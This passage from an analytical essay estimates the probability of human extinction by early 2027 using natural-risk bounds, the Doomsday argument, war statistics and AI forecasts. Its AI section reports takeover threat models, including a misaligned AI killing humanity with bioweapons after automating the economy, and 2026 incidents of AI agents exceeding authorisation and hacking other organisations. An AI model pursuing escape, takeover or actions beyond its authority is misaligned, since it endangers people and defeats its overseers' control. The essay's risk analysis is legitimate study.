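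*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids the problem for some cosmic disasters by looking at when Earth formed instead of how long it has survived. If cosmic events often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. The paper concludes with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than once per billion years on average.

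### Which years should count?

The natural-risk bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. No one could have started a nuclear war or engineered a virus until the last 100 of humanity's 200,000 years, so surviving the earlier years is no evidence that we will survive these dangers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this point with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, even his lower estimate would imply a risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious bound. The one in a thousand is only illustrative, but the example shows how easily a modern danger could exceed a limit based on ancient ones. Modern conditions could also make natural dangers worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning by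 the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bounds don't account for how old threats might interact with the fragile systems we now depend on.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. Under the rule, every value of the yearly probability *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*)^n, which is higher when *p* is lower. The average of *p*, weighted by that probability, is 1/(*n* + 2), and this is the rule's estimate of the chance of the event in the next year.

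The rule gives a definite answer for any period, but it doesn't determine which period to use. The last column of the table counts four-week periods instead of years.

| Safe period counted, up to December 2026 | Extinction in the next year | Extinction in the next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 81 years since 1945 | 1 in 83 (1.2%) | 1 in 1,060 |
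| 4 years since ChatGPT came out | 1 in 6 (17%) | 1 in 54 |

The high figures come from the rule's starting assumption of a 50% chance of extinction in the first year, which a short safe period can't bring down very far, and not from any evidence of danger. The Jeffreys prior, a starting assumption that gives more weight to extreme values of *p*, halves the figure for the period since 1945 to 0.6%. Someone who thought in 1945 that nuclear weapons had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone would have almost the same opinion after 81 safe years. So would someone who had thought the chance was 1 in 1,000, because even at that rate humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving this long.

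The method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is just as weak over so short a period. With *t* = 81, its bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to 2.8% a year. So our survival since 1945 justifies little more than rejecting very high estimates, such as 10% a year.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, warns against counting humanity's years of survival from recent landmarks. There will always be some recent event to choose, and choosing it afterwards makes humanity's future look short. This is a fair criticism of counting from 1945 to predict extinction from any cause. But 1945 is not an arbitrary starting point for estimating the risk from nuclear weapons, because humanity's survival before they existed is little evidence that it will survive them.

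Defenders of low estimates answer that technology is not new. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, notes that weapons kept improving from 1400 to 2000, yet the share of the world's people killed in conflicts each year trended slightly downwards. He has also argued that as people become better at causing damage, they usually become better at preventing it. On his figures, the area that nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962. He thinks forecasters who expect a high risk of extinction pay too little attention to such base rates.

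Colbourn rejected the mammal base rate when he and Grilo discussed their bet. He said that there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years, and that a more relevant precedent might be *Homo sapiens* wiping out its less intelligent relatives. Another approach is to count inventions that people feared. None has killed everyone, but Laplace's rule applied to a list of 50 would still give the next one a 1 in 52 chance of doing so. That is surely too high for most inventions and could be too low for a few. An estimate for a new technology has to rest mainly on how that technology could kill people, because the historical record is too short to use instead.

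### Counting people instead of years

The Doomsday argument also uses only humanity's past, but it gives a much higher risk. It assumes that each of us should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all humans who will ever live. It would then be surprising if we were among the first 1%, so the number of people still to be born is probably not vastly larger than the number already born.

In Simpson's version, if *r* people have been born so far, the chance that at least *m* more will follow is *r*/(*r* + *m*). Humanity therefore has an even chance of ending before another *r* people are born. With roughly 100 billion births so far and 130 million a year, the formula gives about a 0.13% chance of extinction in the next year. Simpson estimates 0.2% a year for the coming century, or about 1 in 6,500 over four weeks.

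This is practically Laplace's rule with births in place of years. It gives a higher probability of extinction because so many people are alive now. A modern year accounts for more than a thousandth of all human births so far, far more than a typical year of the Stone Age.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found the same kind of spread in published versions of the argument. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within the next 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance within a century. If the annual risk is constant, these are about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 450 a year.

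The main objection is that we are more likely to exist at all in a universe with more people in it. A randomly chosen human is a thousand times more likely to have our place in the birth order if 200 billion humans ever live than if 200 trillion do. But if we are a thousand times more likely to exist in the larger population, the two factors cancel, and our place in the order gives no evidence about when humanity will end.

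Simpson replies that the universe could contain many civilisations. Suppose someone numbers the balls in each of several urns from 1 upwards, then mixes all the balls together. For any given total number of balls, you are more likely to draw a number 20 if the balls came from many small urns than from a few enormous ones, because every urn with at least 20 balls has exactly one number 20. Similarly, he argues, favouring a universe with many observers doesn't imply that our own civilisation will be large. He also finds the objection paradoxical, because everyone who accepted it would expect to be living unusually early in their civilisation's history, and most of them would be wrong.

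His reply works only if other civilisations exist, or if we may reason as though they do, and if we are typical of everyone in them. Even then, the result is a starting point for people who know nothing else about the danger. Beard and colleagues rate analytical arguments of this kind "Very Low" for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, though they think such arguments can still inform a prior. For a four-week forecast, we know a great deal that the Doomsday argument doesn't use, such as whether a deadly epidemic is already spreading.

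### From war deaths to human extinction

Forecasters can also use disasters that did happen. Wars vary enormously in size, so forecasters might be able to use the frequency of small and large wars to estimate how often one would kill everybody. Observation selection is much less of a problem here because, unlike extinction, a war that killed 1% or 10% of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it.

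Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, estimated a 0.95% chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2099, or 0.0124% a year. He relied on work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who had fitted a power law to past wars. Under a power law, the chance that a war kills more than *x* people is proportional to 1/*x*^α, for a constant α. If α is a half, close to the value implied by Braumoeller's figures, a war is only ten times less likely to kill more than 100 million people than to kill more than 1 million. Any single war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion combatants, roughly everyone alive, under Braumoeller's fit.

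Grilo considered this far too high. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he expressed combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world population and kept the deadliest 10% of years. He then tried 111 types of statistical distribution and took the median estimate from the 100 that fitted best. Assuming half of all war deaths are combatants, he got a yearly extinction risk of 6.36 × 10^(−14), or about 1 in 16 trillion.

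When Grilo fitted a power law to the same years, he got 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. So the choice of curve explains nearly all of the difference between their estimates, a factor of about two billion. In the worst year on record, combatant deaths were 0.15% of the world population. On Grilo's assumption about civilians, extinction would require a year more than 300 times as deadly, and curves that look alike up to 0.15% can differ greatly beyond it. Among the 102 curves that fitted best, the yearly risk of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%.

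Grilo has a good argument that the power law must fail somewhere. The power law makes the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion exactly as likely as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, even though there aren't 80 billion people. But we can't infer from this whether the curve starts to drop below the power law well before 8 billion deaths or only just short of it.

Clare replied in the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?* that his own estimate had probably been too high and that Grilo's was too low. He argued that the World Wars were so large partly because globalisation and new weapons had made larger wars possible, not just because of bad luck, so data from the 19th century understate what could happen now. He also objected to treating each year as independent, because one terrible year of a war makes another more likely. Grilo answered that counting whole wars instead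 of years made almost no difference, at least for a power law.

They also disagreed about how to combine the curves. Clare preferred some kind of mean, which gives more weight to the curves that imply a high risk. Grilo thought this let a single curve count for too much. His 33 best-fitting curves all gave tiny probabilities, but adding the 34th raised the mean to about 1 in 155,000 a year.

Clare's last objection was that the number was too low. He doubted that a world with a nuclear-armed state at war in Ukraine and more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would destroy itself only once in 15 trillion years. Grilo said that the figure was a prior based on historical deaths, not his final estimate. But a prior that low takes very strong evidence to overcome. Raising it to one in a million a year would require evidence some 16 million times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't.

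In his 2024 follow-up, Grilo used conflict deaths since 1400, including civilians. The median annual extinction risk across his curves was zero, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. He dismissed the 5% figure because humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving six centuries at that rate. This reasoning is sound, but it gives little reason to reject Clare's 0.0124% a year, at which humanity would have had a 93% chance of surviving the same period.

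He then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. Using almost half of the years, he got about the same risk as Clare. Using only the 32 deadliest, he got 9 × 10^(−12) a year, or about 1 in 110 billion. Grilo trusts the second result more because those years are closest to the event being estimated. But the very deadliest years fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, so the 32 years may represent only a handful of wars. The death tolls from that time also depend on a large correction for missing records, which the historian behind the data described as little better than a wild guess.

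Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, had already warned Grilo that the most extreme events are the most distorted by chance, and that data from a true power law can seem to bend downwards at the end. He called the calculations "fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepts that his estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues describe a similar problem with two estimates of the risk that influenza research causes a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. History alone can't justify a figure like 1 in 16 trillion, or even 1 in 8,000.

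### Why killing everyone is so hard

A better reason to expect a low extinction risk from war and most other known dangers is that the last survivors would be very hard to kill. As ÓhÉigeartaigh explains, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans in every environment we inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

A disaster that killed nine people in ten would leave 820 million alive. It would have to kill nine-tenths of the survivors five more times to bring the population down to about 8,200. Each round should also be harder than the one before, because the survivors are not a random sample. After a famine, they are the people who had stored food or a source that didn't fail. After an epidemic, they are those whose immune systems happened to cope and those whom the infection never reached, perhaps on remote islands or at polar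 stations.

Disease can kill most of a population and still fall far short of causing extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, a loss equal to one of the six rounds. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

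Engineered pathogens are harder to dismiss. One assessment rates the chance of extinction from them as "extremely low", while Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. An engineered pathogen with a long incubation period could infect most of humanity before anyone noticed. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, so differences in people's immunity and food stocks might offer much less protection.

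Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance that one of that size hits Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000, or about 1 in 160 million over four weeks. Most such impacts would probably not kill everyone. Researchers disagree about whether some people would survive even a ten-kilometre asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago.

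Nuclear war is much more likely than a large impact, but its worst effects would come from famine, which would leave survivors. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is therefore indirect. A war could wreck international cooperation, or lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening defences against them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that a combination of disasters may be the most plausible way for pathogens to cause extinction. This weakens the argument from six rounds of killing, since people who survive one disaster may be less able to survive the next.

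Combinations of disasters take time, though, as do most single causes. Smoke from a nuclear war could dim the sun for years, and people would starve gradually as harvests failed. An asteroid would also kill mostly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests, and people with stored food would live for months. These dangers could in principle end humanity before 2030, but none is likely to kill everyone between 4 December 2026 and 1 January 2027, even if it struck on the first day. A pathogen could do so only if it had already spread almost everywhere unnoticed. Vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, would be fast enough, but if Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one in a billion years is right, the chance that it happens in those four weeks is less than 1 in 13 billion.

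All of this assumes that nothing is hunting the survivors. That is true of famines and asteroids, and very few human groups have ever wanted to kill everyone. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make anthrax weapons, meant to spare its own several thousand members. Distance and stored food would protect people much less against an opponent that could plan, such as a hostile AI system more capable than the people hiding from it.

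## Could AI cause extinction within a few years?

For AI to cause human extinction by a given deadline, four things have to happen:

1. Capability: someone builds a system able to cause extinction before the deadline.
2. Loss of control: the system escapes human control, or people misuse it.
3. Lethality: the system, or whoever is using it, acts in a way that will kill everyone.
4. Timing: the last person dies before the deadline.

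The chance of extinction by the deadline is the product of the four probabilities, as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If each were 50%, the product would be about 6%.

People often leave out timing, which hardly matters for a forecast about the whole century but matters a great deal when the deadline is four weeks away. Suppose an AI system would take a year from the day it first worked to cause human extinction. It would have to have existed by 1 January 2026 to do so by 1 January 2027, but it could arrive as late as the end of 2029 and still do so by the end of 2030.

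### The case for a high risk

Colbourn (2023) wrote in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* that AGI was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom given AGI was about 90%. By doom he meant human extinction.

He expected developers to reach AGI mainly by spending more on computing power and data. He used estimates that the effective computing power behind the largest AI systems, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would be a thousand times greater in 2025 than in 2022, and a million times greater in 2028. He thought AGI would probably arrive somewhere in that range. Once an AI was as good as the best AI engineers, it could also speed up work on its successors.

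Colbourn bases his 90% estimate on four problems he considers unsolved: giving an AI the right goals, making sure it adopts them, preventing misuse, and coordinating everyone who builds or runs such systems. He thinks failure at any one of them would kill everyone. If humanity had a 56% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it would have only about a 10% chance of solving all four. Colbourn is more pessimistic than that, because he reserves nearly all of his remaining 10% for exotic possibilities, such as that we live in a simulation.

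The argument's weak point is its assumption that every failure is fatal. If humanity failed at all four problems but each failure had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about 34%. Colbourn answers that a superhuman system would exploit even the smallest gap in our defences, so only perfect solutions would be enough. But he concedes in a footnote that a partly successful attempt to give AI human values might leave people alive but in control of only the Earth.

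The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, takes a similar view of the danger but is vaguer about dates. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, but gives no date for extinction. MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out such a system within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

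*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and kills everyone in mid-2030. Scott Alexander explains the delay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could move against humans as early as 2030, because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

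Even in one of the best-known scenarios in which AI quickly causes extinction, extinction comes about three years after superhuman AI. In that scenario, humanity would still be alive on 1 January 2030, when both of Caplan's bets end, and would be extinct by the end of that year.

### Where Colbourn and Grilo disagree

Grilo split his own forecast into two parts when he explained it to Colbourn. He gave a 0.1% chance that gross world product would grow by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance of human extinction if it did. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million. World output normally grows by a few per cent a year, so growth of 30% would suggest that AI had transformed the economy.

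Colbourn didn't split his forecast in the same way, but a 50% chance of extinction within five years and a 90% chance of extinction given AGI imply about a 56% chance that AGI arrives within that period. The table shows how each man's forecast changes when one of his numbers is replaced with the other's. Their forecasts cover slightly different periods, but this matters little because their numbers are so far apart.

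| Forecast | Transformative AI arrives in time | Extinction if it does | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |
| Grilo, with Colbourn's view of AI progress | 56% | 0.01% | 1 in 18,000 |
| Grilo, with Colbourn's view of the danger | 0.1% | 90% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Colbourn | 56% | 90% | 1 in 2 |

Grilo's forecast would rise about 560-fold if he adopted Colbourn's view of AI progress, and 9,000-fold if he adopted Colbourn's view of the danger. Most of the gap therefore comes from their disagreement about how deadly advanced AI would be. Even if Grilo became convinced that AGI was likely within a few years, he could still put the risk of extinction at only 1 in 18,000. His 0.01% chance of extinction given AGI is not unusual, since the XPT superforecasters' medians for 2030 imply the same figure.

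However, Grilo had already settled on a total risk of one in ten million, starting from the lifespans of mammal species, and then guessed two numbers consistent with it. He didn't reach his 0.01% by studying what advanced AI might do. Someone who kept the total fixed but came to expect explosive growth with 50% probability would have to cut the chance of extinction given that growth to one in five million, even though faster progress is no reason to think AI safer.

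Each man put the burden of proof on the other. Grilo said he wasn't convinced by arguments for a risk much above the mammal rate and would like to see a detailed quantitative model. Colbourn wrote he had yet to hear a convincing argument against doom as the default outcome of AGI. A forecaster who finds neither case convincing has no good reason to choose either 0.01% or 90%.

Economic growth is also a poor measure of AI capability. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander predicts that superhuman AI will probably arrive before people have finished deploying roughly human-level AI. If so, a dangerous system could exist while world output was still growing at an ordinary rate. Grilo could be right that 30% growth is very unlikely by 2027 and still underestimate the chance that such a system exists.

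### How soon could a dangerous system exist?

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, had moved from 2027 to 2028. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes a later update that put superintelligence in 2034 and gave no date for extinction.

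*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved forecasts of an "automated coder" earlier. This is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

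On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

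Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They thought the speed-up from AI at Anthropic was already five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

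Lifland and colleagues' methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. They got the February date by keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The model may be wrong, and selecting the few runs that fit doesn't correct it. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

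Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said these were proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which critics see as a threat to its independence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that readers can't see its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

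Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was less surprised by the report than many others were, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worried that some people now treated full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility.

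METR also measures an AI's "task horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) wrote that this length was doubling roughly every seven months, which would put career-length tasks within reach in the mid-2030s. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. At that pace, career-length tasks would be within reach in the early 2030s.

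These measurements come from tasks that researchers can mark as passed or failed, and ordinary work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the systems could handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts implied. The length of real-world tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

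Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hadn't published comparable figures. So he and METR mostly studied different companies and measured different things. AI could double the speed of research while still needing frequent human help. But if it keeps needing that help, forecasts of a fully automated researcher in 2027 are too early.

Statements by the developers mostly support the case for fast progress. *2027* (2026), a blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI's November safety document for a new model rated the model's ability to improve AI as "High". It also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. These companies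 know more than outsiders, but they also benefit when people believe their products are powerful.

Given all this evidence, 0.1% is far too low an estimate of the chance that a dangerous AI system exists by the end of 2027. The evidence has much less bearing on whether people would lose control of such a system, or whether everyone would then die.

### Would people lose control?

Some XPT participants expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the risk would be obvious, and expected regulation to help. Hadshar also records the opposite argument, that people would hand over control because AI would do the work much more efficiently. Optimists pointed out that safety research was growing and that AI could assist it, while pessimists thought the field was falling behind AI development.

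In the summer of 2026, AI agents exceeded what their developers had authorised and broke into other organisations' computer systems. This is evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within limits, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. An agent can break rules to complete a task without having harm as a goal, and people were still able to stop these agents. METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic said the damage from the year's AI hacking incidents had mostly been financial, but warned that 2027 could be worse (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*).

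Faster AI research could make AI harder to control, both because safety researchers would have less time with each new system and because, as Lifland and colleagues warn, companies might use a misaligned AI researcher to build its successors. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They also think China could probably steal the method for training one, so careful behaviour by one company might not be enough.

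A deliberate slowdown would lower the risk, and several of the most alarming forecasts assume there won't be one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of disaster without a slowdown, a 30% chance that governments or companies impose one, and no chance of disaster if they do. The overall chance of disaster is then 35%.

### Would everyone die?

Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily kill anyone. Many XPT participants doubted that even a hostile system could kill all but 5,000 people. They pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who don't depend on the rest of civilisation. Finding and killing these scattered people would take enormous resources.

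It is also unclear why an AI would kill everyone. One team argued that an AI fighting for control of the world would have little reason to exterminate people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea, who would pose no more threat to it than raccoons. Others suggested that an AI might see people as a resource, or look for materials in space instead of on Earth.

This is a good argument against extinction as a by-product of a war for control, because an AI whose only goal was to stop people from switching it off could leave remote villages alone. But participants who gave higher forecasts replied that extinction could also be a side effect of other things an AI does. An AI that used up resources people need, or cooled the planet to suit its computers, could kill people in the Sahara without looking for them. Several AI systems fighting one another could do the same.

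An AI could cause extinction as a side effect without any motive to kill people, but this would usually take longer because it would first have to build enough industry to make the whole planet uninhabitable. A deliberate attack could be faster, but the AI would need a reason to pursue every last survivor. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* combines the two. The AI first covers land with factories and solar panels, then decides that the remaining humans are in the way and kills them with biological weapons and drones.

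XPT participants also expected people to fight back. An AI would have to secure its own supply of chips, minerals and robots while several countries with powerful militaries tried to stop it. The counterargument was that a sufficiently advanced AI might invent technologies that nobody had prepared for, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the argument about defence in more detail. He points out that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. A world with that technology could also have much better air filtering, disease detection and immune protection. He estimates that such measures could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20 or more. Even a partial failure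 would be risky for the AI, which might deter it from attacking.

Buterin's argument depends on three conditions: local authorities, with their own AI systems, must control much of the world's physical security; the leading AI must be unable to disable all their defences by hacking; and it must be unable to persuade people that they don't need any. He thinks these conditions are achievable but not guaranteed. He also expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says that his case gets stronger with more time to prepare. Many of the defences he describes might not be in place if an AI attacked before 2030.

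Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how AI might contribute to extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they concluded AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still do great damage if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that causing extinction would be harder than many people assume.

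RAND's conclusion is strong evidence against extinction by the AI of early 2025, but weaker evidence about a system that outperforms every human expert, because nobody can list all the technologies such a system might develop. Colbourn relies heavily on this uncertainty. He told Grilo that superhuman AI was the only thing likely to kill everyone, because it would be far more powerful than anything else. But greater power doesn't give a system a reason to kill everyone, and an estimate as high as 90% requires nearly every system that escapes control to end up with both the ability and a reason to do so.

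### Four weeks or four years

The most alarmed forecasters of late 2026 mostly give dates for a loss of control, which could come long before extinction. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. In November, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others mean something much milder.

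Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier. It reports that the consensus, even among people who worry most about AI, is that such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

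Jurkovic wrote in a letter to his family on 26 November 2026 that, without a substantial slowdown, there was about a 50% chance that AI would destroy or disempower humanity before the end of 2030. He also gave a 5% to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because AI had taken over or because something had badly disrupted everyday life. He called these personal estimates and has said he sees more risk than many of his peers.

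Neither number is a forecast of extinction, although a headline such as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) is easy to read that way. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) does report an extinction forecast, by a safety researcher leaving Anthropic, but it covers ten years. At a constant rate, 10% over ten years would be about 1 in 1,240 over four weeks.

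A constant rate makes little sense, though, if extinction requires a system that doesn't exist yet. Counted from November, Lifland's three months end in February 2027 and Christiano's six months end in May. Both dates fall after 1 January 2027, and extinction would come later still unless it coincided with the loss of control.

Colbourn's forecast from October 2023 shows how much the estimate depends on this delay. If AGI was equally likely to arrive at any time in the following five years, and had a 90% chance of killing everyone immediately, humanity had about a 43% chance of surviving until 4 December 2026. Its survival until then is therefore only weak evidence that he was wrong, and the chance of extinction in the next four weeks would be about 3%. But if AGI needed a year to kill everyone, it would have had to arrive around the end of 2025 to cause extinction in those four weeks, and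 even *AI 2027* didn't forecast it that early.

The table uses invented numbers for a forecaster who expects dangerous AI soon. This forecaster gives a 50% chance that people lose control of a capable system or misuse it and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it eventually kills everyone.

| Deadline | Capable system exists | Last death comes in time | Extinction by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
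| 1 January 2027 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 400,000 |
| End of 2027 | 50% | 5% | 1 in 160 |
| 1 January 2030 | 85% | 40% | 1 in 12 |
| End of 2030 | 90% | 70% | 1 in 6 |

Leaving out the timing column would make this forecaster's risk for 1 January 2027 a thousand times higher, at 1 in 400. It would raise the risk for the end of 2030 only from about 16% to 23%.

The 0.1% for January allows for exceptions to the delay. An AI that depended on human workers for electricity and chips would have a reason to wait until it could replace them. A system that didn't care about its own survival would have no such reason, and neither would a person using AI to build a weapon. A capable system might also have escaped control already without anyone noticing. One person replying to Lifland asked what would follow if humanity had lost control three months earlier. If the forecaster gave these possibilities more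 weight by raising both January percentages tenfold, the chance of extinction by 1 January 2027 would be 1 in 4,000.

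## How much should possible error raise a tiny probability?

Grilo used statistics on wars to estimate that the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 16 trillion. The estimate holds only if the reasoning behind it is correct, and people reason incorrectly far more often than once in 16 trillion attempts. Anyone using the estimate also has to judge how likely the reasoning is to be wrong, and how large the risk would be if it is.

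### A formula for mistaken arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A stand for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is all that a risk report can supply, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure.

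Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, which is still tiny but about a hundred times the report's figure. About 99% of the total comes from the possible flaw, so if the analysts refined their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 1%.

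The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. A reasonable starting point is the estimate we would have made without the argument. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Scott Alexander concludes that an argument we trust only 99% can lower our estimate by at most a factor of a hundred. In the example above, someone who thought the risk was 1 in 10,000 before reading the report should think it is about 1 in 10 million afterwards. The size of that drop depends on how far they trust the argument and hardly at all on the report's own figure.

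Ord and colleagues argue that when the report's figure is extremely low, practically any alternative is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a mistake could just as easily have made the figure too high. Alexander gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. If the model turned out to be flawed and we had no other information, we would go back to about 50%. If a person had hallucinated an angel announcing the same number, nobody would accept it on the grounds that the angel was as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic.

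Grilo's war estimate shows how large the correction can be. If war deaths follow Clare's power law all the way up to extinction, the risk of extinction is 0.0124% a year. A 10% chance that they do would by itself contribute about 1 in 81,000 a year. The total would be practically the same whether the risk under Grilo's preferred curves is 1 in 16 trillion or zero.

### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

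Ord and colleagues' main example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine that smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started, critics feared it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. Alexander saw people online use this argument to put the risk as low as 1 in 10^25.

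The simple version has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might be moving fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built their 2008 safety analysis from three arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail:

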